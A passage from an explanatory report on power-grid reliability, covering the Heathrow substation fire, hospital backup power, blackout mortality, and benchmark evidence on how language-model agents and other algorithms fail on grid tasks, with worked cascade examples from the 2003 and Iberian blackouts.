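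In a third case, between the planned rota and the automatic relays, the system operator telephones companies and tells them to shed load at short notice. Until recently, the Grid Code ruled out protecting critical sites in such cases. ESO's *Code Administrator Consultation GC0161* (2023) proposed allowing protection where technically feasible, but not requiring it. Utility Week reported that the regulator had approved a similar change for the second tranche of demand.

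For the fastest emergencies, an engineer determines which hospitals could lose power months earlier, when assigning feeders to relay stages. An algorithm, even an opaque one, could reasonably propose these assignments, because people have time to check each one against a map. The assignments should account for the generation on each feeder as well as the demand. In 2019 the relays shed 892 megawatts, but the load on the transmission system fell by only about 350 megawatts, most likely because the same feeders also carried about 550 megawatts of local generation. A feeder with a hospital and a large solar farm would be a terrible one to disconnect on a sunny afternoon, because the hospital would lose power and the grid would lose the solar farm's output.

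### How Heathrow closed with two of its three supplies working

North Hyde substation in west London had three large transformers, two in service and one on standby. At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, one of the two in service failed and caught fire. The standby transformer switched in automatically, and for the next 28 minutes no customer lost power, as the N-1 rule requires.

But the burning transformer stood next to the other original transformer. At 23:49 fire damage tripped the second transformer, along with the standby, which was now connected to the same circuit. North Hyde lost all its supplies, and 71,655 customers lost power.

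During those 28 minutes, readings of voltage and flow would have shown two healthy transformers carrying the load. An algorithm that used only those readings could not have detected that one of them was beside a fire. Contingency analysis could have shown what would happen if the remaining circuit failed, but not that its failure had become likely.

The fire probably began when moisture got into a bushing, the insulated connection through which high voltage enters the transformer. An oil sample from July 2018 had shown moisture at a level that the owner's guidance described as a sign of "an imminent fault". NESO found that the owner had recorded the reading but had not acted on it. Cedrec's *Heathrow substation fire blamed on preventable safety failures* (2025) reports that the site's fire suppression system had not worked since 2022. The regulator opened a formal investigation.

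Heathrow had three independent supply points, and only one depended on North Hyde. But each supplied different parts of the airport, and the airport normally kept them separate. If it had joined them permanently, a fault on the public grid could have driven damaging currents through the airport's own cables. Moving terminals from the dead supply to the live ones therefore required manual switching, which the airport's technical staff expected to take 10 to 12 hours.

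Generators kept the runway lights on, so aircraft could still land safely. But some terminals and several airport-wide systems had no power, and at 01:11 the chief operating officer closed Heathrow. Engineers began switching at about 02:00 and restored power to every terminal by 10:56 and to the rest of the network by 14:23. Staff then had to check safety systems before passengers could return. Airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights, according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

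Heathrow's managers had known that losing a supply point would stop operations. They judged such a loss very unlikely, and NESO found no evidence that they had rehearsed for it. The transmission system's reliability in 2023/24 was 99.999930%, or about 22 seconds of lost supply a year on average, which makes their judgement easier to understand. But that average is a poor guide to how long the next interruption will last. The network companies and NESO said they had not known what the loss of one supply point would do to the airport.

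The outage removed 96 megavolt-amperes of demand (roughly, megawatts) from a national total of 23,540 megawatts. That is 0.4%, about a ninth of what the relays shed in 2019, and it closed the busiest airport in Europe. This matters a good deal for any algorithm that helps decide what to disconnect. Suppose it minimises

H = Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ · tᵢ

where Pᵢ is the power cut off at site i, tᵢ is how long the cut lasts and wᵢ is the harm per megawatt-hour. If the designer sets every w to the same value, an airport terminal counts for no more than a warehouse with the same demand. The right weights are in the lower rows of the chain, with the sites' own engineers. Even then the formula is too simple, because harm does not grow steadily with time. Heathrow could perhaps have ridden out ten minutes, and a hospital is fine until the fuel runs out.

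### How fast backup power starts and how long it lasts

American fire codes require hospital generators to power the circuits that lives depend on within 10 seconds of a power cut. British wiring rules allow 15 seconds for most medical safety supplies but only half a second for the lamps over an operating table, so those lamps need batteries. International airport standards allow one second for the most important runway lights in very poor visibility and 15 seconds for many others.

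Requirements for how long backup power must last are looser. Under the British rules, the 15-second supply should generally be able to run for 24 hours. American accreditors have long asked hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but hospitals don't have to store 96 hours of fuel. They can plan instead to have fuel delivered under contract or to evacuate.

All four hospitals in the 2019 power cut got their backup power, which is reassuring but weak evidence that generators are reliable. Even if each generator had a 50% chance of failing, all four would work about one time in 16. A better estimate, from Marqusee and Jenket in 2020, is that a single well-maintained emergency diesel generator has about an 80% chance of running through a two-week outage. If the risk is constant from hour to hour, this implies one failure in roughly 1,500 hours of running, or a 1.6% chance of failure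 on the first day.

Routine tests would rarely catch such a failure. American hospitals must run their generators under load for 30 minutes a month, or six hours a year. At one failure in 1,500 hours, a hospital's generator would fail during a test about once in 250 years. The tests do find dead starter batteries and stuck switches, but they provide little evidence of whether a generator would keep running for 20 hours.

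### Twenty hospitals at once

Now suppose that a regional blackout cuts the grid supply to 20 hospitals, and that each has a 2% chance of losing its backup power during the first day. The expected number left without power is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

If the failures are independent, there is about a 67% chance that every hospital keeps its power. The chance that five or more lose power is about 1 in 26,000, so a health authority could reasonably plan to move patients out of one or two hospitals.

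Suppose next that the blackout lasts longer than the fuel in the tanks, that ten of the hospitals rely on the same fuel supplier, and that there is a 5% chance the supplier can't deliver. Its depot may have no power for its pumps, or the roads may be jammed because the traffic lights are out. To keep the comparison simple, leave the 2% as it was. The expected number becomes

20 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.98 = 0.89.

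The average has only about doubled, but the chance that at least ten hospitals lose power together is now 5%, and no ambulance service could move all their patients at once.

A second fuel supplier or a bigger tank would help each hospital far more than a second generator. If two generators fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.02², or 0.04%, and the first term falls from 0.4 to 0.008. The second term hardly changes, because neither generator can run without fuel. All these figures are illustrative, but hospitals have had this problem. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded the basement fuel pumps of Bellevue Hospital in New York, and staff had to carry fuel up the stairs to the undamaged generators on the 13th floor.

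The length of a blackout can matter as much as its size. If an algorithm's error cuts power to 20 hospitals for an hour, they depend on their generators starting. If the power stays off for three days, they also depend on the fuel supplier, the roads and the telephone network.

### Deaths in New York in August 2003

The best evidence that blackouts kill people far from the failed equipment comes from New York City. Anderson and Bell (2012) fitted a statistical model to the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005, accounting for weather, season and long-term trends. They used it to estimate how many people would have died on August 14 and 15, 2003, without the blackout, and measured the blackout's effect as the ratio of actual to expected deaths.

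Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%). Together, these increases came to about 90 extra deaths, a 28% rise according to a later review, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. This implies that the city would otherwise have had about 320 deaths over the two days, nearly all from disease. The interval for disease therefore corresponds to about 40 to 130 extra deaths, so the estimate of 90 is rough, but the true number is very unlikely to have been zero.

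The intervals don't account for all the uncertainty. The data included only one such blackout, so its estimated effect also includes the effect of anything else unusual about those two days. The risk of death stayed raised for the rest of the month, which suggests that the blackout did more than hasten by a few days the deaths of people who were already dying. If that were all it did, deaths should have dipped below normal afterwards.

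Evidence from other outages is mixed. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on deaths in Tokyo. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 extra deaths after the 2025 blackout in Spain, with an interval from 35 fewer than normal to 330 more. The strongest evidence that outages increase deaths comes from Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma, because the hurricane hit the whole state but only some homes lost power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that residents of homes that lost power had about 25% higher odds of dying within a week.

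Many of the likely causes in New York were unrelated to hospital generators. Lifts and underground trains stopped, so frail people had to climb stairs in August. Pharmacies closed, ambulances took longer to arrive, and buildings of more than six floors lost the pumps for their drinking water. Prezant, Clair and colleagues (*Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*) traced a rise in ambulance calls and hospital visits to the failure of breathing equipment. Even a hospital whose backup worked perfectly would therefore have had more patients to treat while running on generators.

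Tracing a feeder only as far as the hospital misses people who depend on electrical medical equipment at home. In Britain, households on the register of vulnerable customers would still lose power in turn during rota cuts. National Grid advises anyone who relies on such equipment and has no plan for a power cut to speak to their healthcare provider.

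## Listing the ways an opaque algorithm can fail

A failing algorithm can keep putting plausible numbers on the screen instead of crashing, so operators need to know in advance what each kind of failure looks like.

| Failure | How it happens | Grid example | What an operator might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Conditions differ from those in the training data | A new data centre switches to its own generators, and demand drops in a way the forecast never covered | Large errors soon after something on the grid has changed |
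| Wrong or missing measurements | A meter fails or a reading arrives late, and the algorithm uses it anyway | A line still appears in service an hour after it tripped | Output that conflicts with nearby meters or a call from the field |
| Badly chosen objective | Training rewards something other than what operators need | A controller keeps every voltage within limits by using up the reserves for the next fault | Good readings but shrinking margins |
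| False confidence | The confidence score stays high when the answer is unreliable | A stability model shows 99% during a disturbance unlike any in its training data | High confidence alongside strange readings |
| Silent stalling | The program stops working but its last output stays on the screen | A forecast stops updating at 14:00 | A perfectly flat line on a chart, or an unusually quiet alarm list |
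| Gradual loss of accuracy | The grid changes slowly and the model does not | Rooftop solar spreads, and the demand forecast runs too high on sunny afternoons | Errors that are mostly in one direction |
| Changed behaviour after an update | A new version changes answers that used to be right | The new version is better in storms and worse on public holidays | Different advice in a familiar situation |
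| Inconsistent answers | A language model chooses its words partly at random and is sensitive to phrasing | The same outage request gets a yes at nine o'clock and a no at ten | A different answer when someone asks again |

Several of these failures can occur together, and an attacker can cause some of them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, also warns about false alarms, which distract operators and can lead them to make errors.

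### Strange readings and false confidence

Distribution shift and a broken meter can look the same on a screen. Suppose a model was never trained on temperatures below −10 °C, and one night it receives a reading of −25 °C. The operator should discard the reading if the sensor is faulty, but keep it and distrust the model if the night really is that cold.

A correct reading can also arrive too late, which Al-Refai and colleagues include among the conditions an agent has to withstand. If an agent spends ten minutes studying an outage, the grid may change in the meantime and leave its advice out of date.

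The model's confidence score may be no help. Many classifiers add up weighted readings to get a total, z, and convert it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model uses this formula to predict whether the grid would survive a particular fault, and ordinary readings give z = 2, or 88% confidence that it would. A faulty meter then shows three times the true value. If that reading dominates the total, z rises to about 6 and the confidence to 99.8%. The faulty reading increases the model's confidence even though the training data contained nothing like it. Large neural networks are more complicated, but many end with the same step.

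### Slow changes and software updates

The operator on shift would have trouble noticing a gradual loss of accuracy. Suppose a demand forecast is typically wrong by 100 megawatts in either direction, and new rooftop solar adds a bias of 5 megawatts each month. After eight months the bias is 40 megawatts, which is hard to see on any one day. If the random errors are independent, they largely cancel over 30 days, and their average is typically about 100/√30, or 18 megawatts, so the bias would stand out on a monthly chart.

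An update can do harm even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose the old version is wrong in 30 of 1,000 test cases and the new one in 20, but only five of the errors are the same. The update has fixed 25 cases and broken 15. Experienced operators may have learned when to distrust the old version, and that knowledge is now partly wrong.

### How a good average hides failure in an emergency

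Suppose a control room compares two demand forecasts over a year of 8,760 hours, ten of which fall in a severe storm. For simplicity, assume the size of each forecast's error is constant during the storm hours and constant across the other 8,750 hours.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the 8,750 ordinary hours | 100 MW | 110 MW |
| Error in the 10 storm hours | 2,000 MW | 400 MW |
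| Average error over the year | 102 MW | 110 MW |
| Root-mean-square error over the year | 121 MW | 111 MW |

Forecast A has the better average. But if the control room holds 1,000 megawatts of reserves, those reserves cover only half of forecast A's error in the storm, and they easily cover all of forecast B's.

The last row gives the square root of the average squared error. Large errors count for more in this measure, and forecast B does better on it. Choosing between the two measures also means choosing an objective, because a developer who trains a model to minimise the simple average is favouring forecasts like A.

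A badly chosen objective can also leave the grid vulnerable while the readings look excellent. If a voltage controller is penalized only when a voltage leaves its permitted range, nothing in its objective rewards keeping generator capacity in reserve to support voltage after the next fault. The operator would have to watch the remaining capacity as well as the voltages. Conventional control rooms face the same problem. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, an operator in Ohio phoned power stations to ask for more voltage support, and several replied that they were at or near their limit.

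### The alarm failure of 14 August 2003

That operator worked for FirstEnergy, the utility whose alarm system failed later that afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the failure almost minute by minute.

The last valid alarm reached the control room at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it until its buffers overflowed. At 14:41 the server that ran the program failed. The EMS automatically moved the server's software, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup machine, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds took as long as 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid values.

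FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both servers but did not tell the operators. At 15:08 they restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and did not learn that the alarms had stopped until an operator told them at 15:42.

The missing alarms also led operators to reject accurate information. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called about a line that had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines tripped after touching trees, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating.

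The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), might have warned FirstEnergy, but its state estimator and contingency analysis were effectively out of use from 12:15 to 16:04. The trouble began when the estimator's data showed a line in service that was out. An analyst corrected this by 13:00, but while investigating he had turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and he went to lunch without turning it back on.

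Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but by then another line had tripped and its status was wrong too. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption. The tools returned to normal about two minutes before the cascade began.

MISO's estimator at least failed visibly. Because the measured flows contradicted the circuit equations, the program produced a large mismatch or no solution. A neural network trained to do the same job might have returned a normal-looking estimate from the same faulty data, unless its designers had added a check against those equations.

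FirstEnergy's alarm program gave no such warning, though it involved no machine learning. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the program was part of a system with about four million lines of code. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* quotes a company spokesman as saying the fault had "never evidenced itself until that day". A learned model could stall in the same way, since it also depends on ordinary servers and software, and a backup that copies its state could also copy the fault. But the alarm failure doesn't show how often a learned model gives wrong answers while running normally.

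### The Blue Cut Fire of 2016

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit between two wires of a 500-kilovolt line. Relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. Solar farms across the region reduced their output by nearly 1,200 megawatts, even though the fault had not disconnected any of them, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

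About 700 megawatts of this loss came from a false reading. Inverters, which convert solar panels' direct current into alternating current, measured a frequency below 57 hertz and shut down, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.

An inverter works out frequency from how quickly the voltage wave moves through its cycle, and the short circuit shifted the wave abruptly. A shift of Δθ degrees during a measuring time T changes the measured frequency by

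Δf = Δθ / (360 · T)

If an inverter measures frequency over 10 milliseconds, a backward phase shift of 11 degrees looks like a drop of about 3 hertz, from 60 to 57. Over a full second, the same shift would look like a drop of only 0.03 hertz.

Manufacturers had set the inverters to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz because they believed a NERC standard required it. The standard's table listed an "instantaneous trip" at that frequency. NERC recommended clarifying that generators may trip then but do not have to. Inverters supplying about another 450 megawatts paused their output because the voltage had dipped below 90% of normal, as their settings specified. The event therefore combined a wrong measurement with badly chosen rules, and most of the equipment operated as set.

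The local utility and California's system operator then looked for similar cases and by May 2017 had found eleven, including four on the day of the fire. Manufacturers played recordings of the fault into their inverters and reproduced the false reading. The agreed remedy was for inverters to wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency, long enough for a false reading from a 42-millisecond fault to disappear.

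A learned controller that takes frequency as an input could receive the same false reading. Engineers could replay the fault to it too, but they would probably have to retrain it or put a conventional filter in front of it rather than change one setting.

Even with conventional inverters, the remedy addressed only the false frequency reading. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from the body that oversees grid reliability in western North America, describes four more disturbances in 2024. Relays again cleared the original faults correctly, but the largest disturbance still reduced solar and wind generation by 1,046 megawatts.

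### What language-model agents get wrong on grid tasks

Evidence about learned systems themselves is more recent, and much of it concerns agents built from language models. In *PowerBench*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 300 questions about power equipment. Real operating data is confidential, so they generated two years of hourly readings for 761 fictional devices, with matching inspection and fault reports. An agent had 50 tool calls and five minutes to find the relevant documents and readings and do the calculations. An answer counted as correct only if every part of it was right.

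| Model | Follow one device after an inspection | Reapply a fault rule | Compare several devices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.0% | 88.9% | 48.7% | 74.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.0% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 86.7% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 48.3% | 85.6% | 2.7% | 45.5% |

The averages again obscure differences between tasks: Doubao-Seed-Evolving did very well on single devices but got every comparison wrong. The average also gives each type of task equal weight, although half the questions were comparisons. With each question weighted equally, the best model scored 68% (204 of 300).

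The models failed at different stages. On the comparisons, 97% of Kimi-K3's tool calls worked, and it retrieved about 68% of the evidence it needed. Missing evidence accounts for some of its errors, but Wang and colleagues attribute many of them to the later steps of analysing each device and comparing the results. Qwen3.8-Max had trouble much earlier, with 81% of its tool calls returning errors on the fault-rule questions. Both models nearly always submitted answers in the required format, so the format would rarely have shown an operator that something had gone wrong.

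Agents do much better on small, self-contained problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) contains 41 engineering tasks, most on networks of only a few substations, and uses a program to recalculate the physics of each answer. The two strongest agents earned full marks on 38 and 39 tasks, and on 40 and 41 in newly generated versions of the tasks.

Four cheaper models had average scores between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1. These results matter because companies often choose smaller models that they can run themselves, to save money and protect confidential data. One of the models' mistakes was a fault current a thousand times too small, which is what confusing amperes with kiloamperes would produce. An engineer who relied on that figure could choose a circuit breaker far too weak to interrupt a real fault. Another answer gave the opposite of the correct conclusion about whether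 a generator would stay connected through a disturbance, which was the issue in the Blue Cut event.

The software around a model also affects its results. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 with one agent program and 0.44 with another, so updating the agent program could change the advice even if the model stays the same. But Trashchenkov ran each combination only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

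In grid security studies, the most dangerous mistake is to call an unsafe grid safe. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, call this a "false-safe" conclusion when the agent has no valid calculation to support it. Their test network has 46 lines and transformers, so 1,035 pairs could fail together. They class the worst 52 pairs as dangerous and let the agent simulate only 80 pairs. An agent that chose its 80 at random would find about four dangerous ones. If it then reported that the grid had four problems, the report would be badly wrong, even though every calculation behind it could be correct.

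The benchmark's false-safe rate is the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's supported report, but a report can contain only 20 pairs. Even a perfect agent would therefore leave out 32 of the 52 dangerous pairs and score 62%.

Agents can also get a wrong answer from a tool that works. *PowerDAG* (2026) describes silent failures in which an agent calls a tool before completing a step the tool depends on. For example, an agent might add a solar farm to a network model and read the voltages without recalculating them. The voltages would look normal but belong to the old network. PowerDAG's software checks for such missing steps and retrieves worked examples of similar tasks. With this help, the models in its test correctly answered between 92.67% and 98% of 150 questions about local distribution networks, getting between three and 11 wrong.

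Conventional calculation tools remove another source of error. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), agents that used a solver for power flow and electric-car charging matched the solver's results in every case tested. The outright failures came from language models working alone. Wind forecasting had no trusted solver, and no combination of model and prompting method was best at every forecasting range.

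### Best performance and dependable performance

A single score also does not show whether a model would give the same answer again. According to CISA's guidance, developers usually build some randomness into language models, so identical questions can produce different answers. An operator who gets a correct answer once can't assume that the same question will get a correct answer the next time.

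In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of 18 AI models in November 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. With several tries, they could solve at least one question in every group. But when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

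The percentages do not carry over to a control room, because the questions are not about the grid and the researchers built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But in a control room, too, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of answering 20 questions in a shift without a mistake.

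Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A control-room assistant that reads flows from an image of the network diagram is therefore likely to be less dependable than one that receives them as numbers from the EMS.

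## Judging how far one failure can spread

An algorithm's mistake may waste five minutes of an operator's time or black out a region, depending on what it sets off. An error can spread in four main ways. A wrong action can overload other parts of the grid. It can also cut power to telephone masts or water pumps that hospitals, airports and the grid itself rely on. If a product has a flaw, every control room that bought it can have the same flaw. And automatic systems can react to one another before anyone can step in.

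### One wrong switching action on three lines

Suppose three lines with the same electrical properties bring 240 megawatts into a city, 80 on each. Lines 1 and 3 can carry 150 megawatts each. Line 2 can also carry 150 in winter, but on a hot afternoon its wires sag towards the trees and its limit drops to 110. An algorithm that recommends switching still uses line 2's winter limit. It suggests opening line 1 to lower a high voltage and calculates that the other two lines will then carry 120 megawatts each, well within 150, and the operator agrees.

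| Stage | Line 1 | Line 2 (limit 110) | Line 3 (limit 150) | Load shedding needed to stop here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW | None |
| Operator opens line 1 | Open | 120 MW | 120 MW | 20 MW |
| Line 2 trips | Open | Tripped | 240 MW | 90 MW |
| Line 3 trips | Open | Tripped | Tripped | Too late: the city has lost all 240 MW |

After line 1 opens, line 2 is only 9% over its limit, and the operator may have many minutes to notice and close line 1 again. Once line 2 trips, line 3 is 60% over its limit, and a relay may disconnect it within seconds.

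The N-1 rule would have prevented this if it had been applied with the correct limit. Losing line 1 or line 3 puts half the load on line 2, so the three lines can safely bring in only 220 megawatts. The city was already taking 240 megawatts before any switching began. But contingency analysis would miss the problem if it used the same wrong limit, so a second check adds little unless its data come from a different source.

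On a real network, the next component to fail can be hundreds of miles from the last, as Korkali, Veneman and colleagues point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014).

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, which do not include AI.

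The central problem was excessive voltage, which depends heavily on reactive power. This is power that surges back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces it raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both, and its net production is roughly

Q = V²B − XP²/V²

where V is the voltage, P the power flowing through the line, and B and X are constants of the line. A typical 200-kilometre line at 400 kilovolts might produce about 18 units (megavars) when it carries 500 megawatts, but 97 when it carries 200. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

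The first significant voltage swings that day came at 10:30, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the panel's media briefing. Later in the morning, power and voltage began to oscillate across the grid. Operators damped the oscillations with measures the French and Spanish companies had agreed in advance, but these reduced the load on some lines, and the voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range.

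Spain's grid absorbed less reactive power than it could have, for several reasons. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, when the voltage was low during the oscillations. They had to switch the reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service. Many wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required, and the rules set no financial penalty for this.

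The voltage margin was also small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, but generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, as Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A generator's transformer trips, and 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
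| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid; automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The last of these times comes from Digital Substation, a trade publication, and the others from the panel or from accounts of its report. Each disconnection removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the flow on nearby lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which disconnected more plants. Small rooftop solar systems disconnected too. Within 32 seconds of the transformer trip, Spain had lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900.

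Load shedding could not stop the collapse. It is designed to correct falling frequency. Cutting off customers does not absorb reactive power, and it can make high voltage worse because it further reduces the load on the lines. The panel recommended redesigning the automatic defences to handle fast changes in voltage.

Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026). This rise blacked out two countries, but it was not a violation on the European scale for grading incidents because the scale counts high voltage only after 30 seconds.

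Digital Substation reports that the system had also passed the operators' N-1 calculations that morning. Contingency analysis can predict a chain of disconnections only if it includes the settings that make each plant disconnect. At least ten of the trips did not comply with the rules, and local network companies could not see the output of solar systems below 1 megawatt. Even after the event, the panel could not explain every disconnection because several plant owners had no fault records, according to pv magazine.

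*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, notes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much more inertia, the energy stored in rotating machines. Some early commentary had blamed a shortage of inertia or renewable energy. UKERC adds that renewable plants could control voltage, but Spain's rules did not require it. The Spanish operator had asked for a change and was waiting for approval. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) puts more weight on how oscillations and voltage affected each other, which he thinks engineers had overlooked. These explanations are compatible. According to Power Magazine, no single factor would have been enough to cause the blackout, but the panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

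AEA reports that restoration began at 12:44, when hydroelectric stations in Spain and Portugal started up without outside power. By 15:30 Spain had eight separate islands of restored supply, although some first attempts had failed and some lines kept tripping, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00, almost 15 and a half hours after the collapse, which had taken about half a minute.

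### How the blackout reached hospitals and airports

Large hospitals in Catalonia could run on their generators for 24 to 50 hours, according to Ara's *Nearly 5,000 medical tests and 500 operations postponed*. They treated emergencies but postponed about 4,800 tests and 500 operations, partly to save energy. The mobile network failed too, so hospitals had trouble reaching one another. In Barcelona, 975 alarms from people who receive care at home did not get through.

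Portuguese hospitals had more serious trouble. *When the lights went out* (2025), written partly by people who helped coordinate the response, describes hospitals where electric water pumps stopped and dialysis became impossible. A minister said one of the country's largest maternity hospitals had an hour of generator power left, though the prime minister denied that any hospital had reached its limit. The civil protection authority took nearly five hours to find out how much generator fuel the hospitals had. Some hospitals switched off their scanners to save power, so Coimbra had to take their stroke patients. The account draws on news reports and its authors' own experience, so it is better evidence of how the trouble spread than of how many patients it harmed.

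During the power outage in Spain and Portugal, airlines cancelled nearly 45% of departures from Lisbon and about 33% from Seville, but only 205 of the 3,005 scheduled across Spain, or 7%, according to Aviation News' *Hundreds of flights cancelled during Spain and Portugal power outage* (2025). About 80,000 passengers were affected, according to Calder's *Tens of thousands stranded by flight cancellations after huge Spain-Portugal power outage* (2025).

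ENAIRE, which runs air traffic control in Spain, had backup power at its control centres and at 378 radar, navigation and radio sites, and all of its equipment stayed available during the blackout. But its data travelled over the networks of two independent telecoms companies. In some regions both networks failed when their backup power ran out, so radar data stopped arriving and ENAIRE had to reduce traffic. This account comes from one of ENAIRE's directors in CANSO's *How ENAIRE managed airspace when the lights went out* (2025), which otherwise presents the day as a success. Using two suppliers protected ENAIRE against a fault at one of them, but both depended on the same grid.

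### When two networks depend on each other

The dependence can also run both ways, since a telecoms network needs electricity and a control room needs telecoms to see and operate the grid. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), published in *Nature* in 2010, presents the best-known model of this problem.

In the model, each power station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same power station. The power stations are linked to each other in one network and the computers in another. A node keeps working only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. If random damage disables some power stations, their computers stop. Losing them breaks the computer network into pieces, the small pieces stop working, and the power stations that depend on those computers stop too.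 The process repeats until nothing else fails.

Let k be the average number of links per node and p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage. In a single random network, the fraction S that still works at the end satisfies

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

where e^(−kS) is the chance that a node has no link to the main cluster. When S is small, the right-hand side is about pkS, so a main cluster can exist only if pk is greater than 1. The critical surviving fraction is therefore 1/k.

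In a coupled pair, a node needs a link to the main cluster in both networks, so the bracket is squared:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

For small S, the right-hand side is now about pk²S², which is much smaller than S, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. Either a large cluster survives or none does. Solving the equation numerically gives a critical fraction of about 2.455/k.

With four links per node, a single network breaks up when random damage removes 75% of it, but a pair of networks that depend on each other breaks up at about 39%. The pair also fails abruptly. About 31% of its nodes still work just before that point and almost none do just after it, whereas a single network shrinks gradually to nothing. Highly connected nodes help a single network survive random damage, but they help much less in a pair because each may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

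The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions are harsh. A substation goes on carrying power when its data link fails, and a telephone mast usually has a battery. Korkali and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal in 2017, replaced these assumptions with a model of power flows on the Polish grid, which had 2,383 nodes. They connected a varying share of the nodes to a communications network, disabled 5% of the nodes at random and tested three designs:

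| Design | What happens to communications and power | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications keep working when the power fails | Grid becomes more robust |
| Non-ideal | Communications are more likely to fail where more customers have lost power | Grid becomes more robust |
| Vulnerable | Generators and customers disconnect as soon as their communications fail | Grid becomes less robust |

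More connections helped in the first two designs because the control centre could detect overloaded lines and reduce generation or demand before the lines tripped. Korkali and colleagues regard the third design as unrealistic because engineers try to avoid it.

Other models suggest that a moderate number of connections between networks is safest. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), some connections reduce the largest cascades because a neighbouring network can absorb excess load, but too many let neighbouring networks pass on their own failures. Korkali and colleagues instead found that the best level of coupling was always none or all.

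This result is encouraging for well-designed control systems, but it comes from a simulation in which the control centre always chose the best available action. An algorithm that chose badly would send wrong commands over the same connections, and more connections would let it do more damage.

On 28 April, Spain's telecoms networks resembled the ideal design until their batteries ran out, and then the non-ideal one. How far a control-room algorithm's failure spreads depends largely on what equipment does when commands stop arriving. If the equipment holds a safe setting, the failure may stay small, but if it disconnects, the grid starts to resemble the non-ideal design.

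### Data centres and other automatic systems

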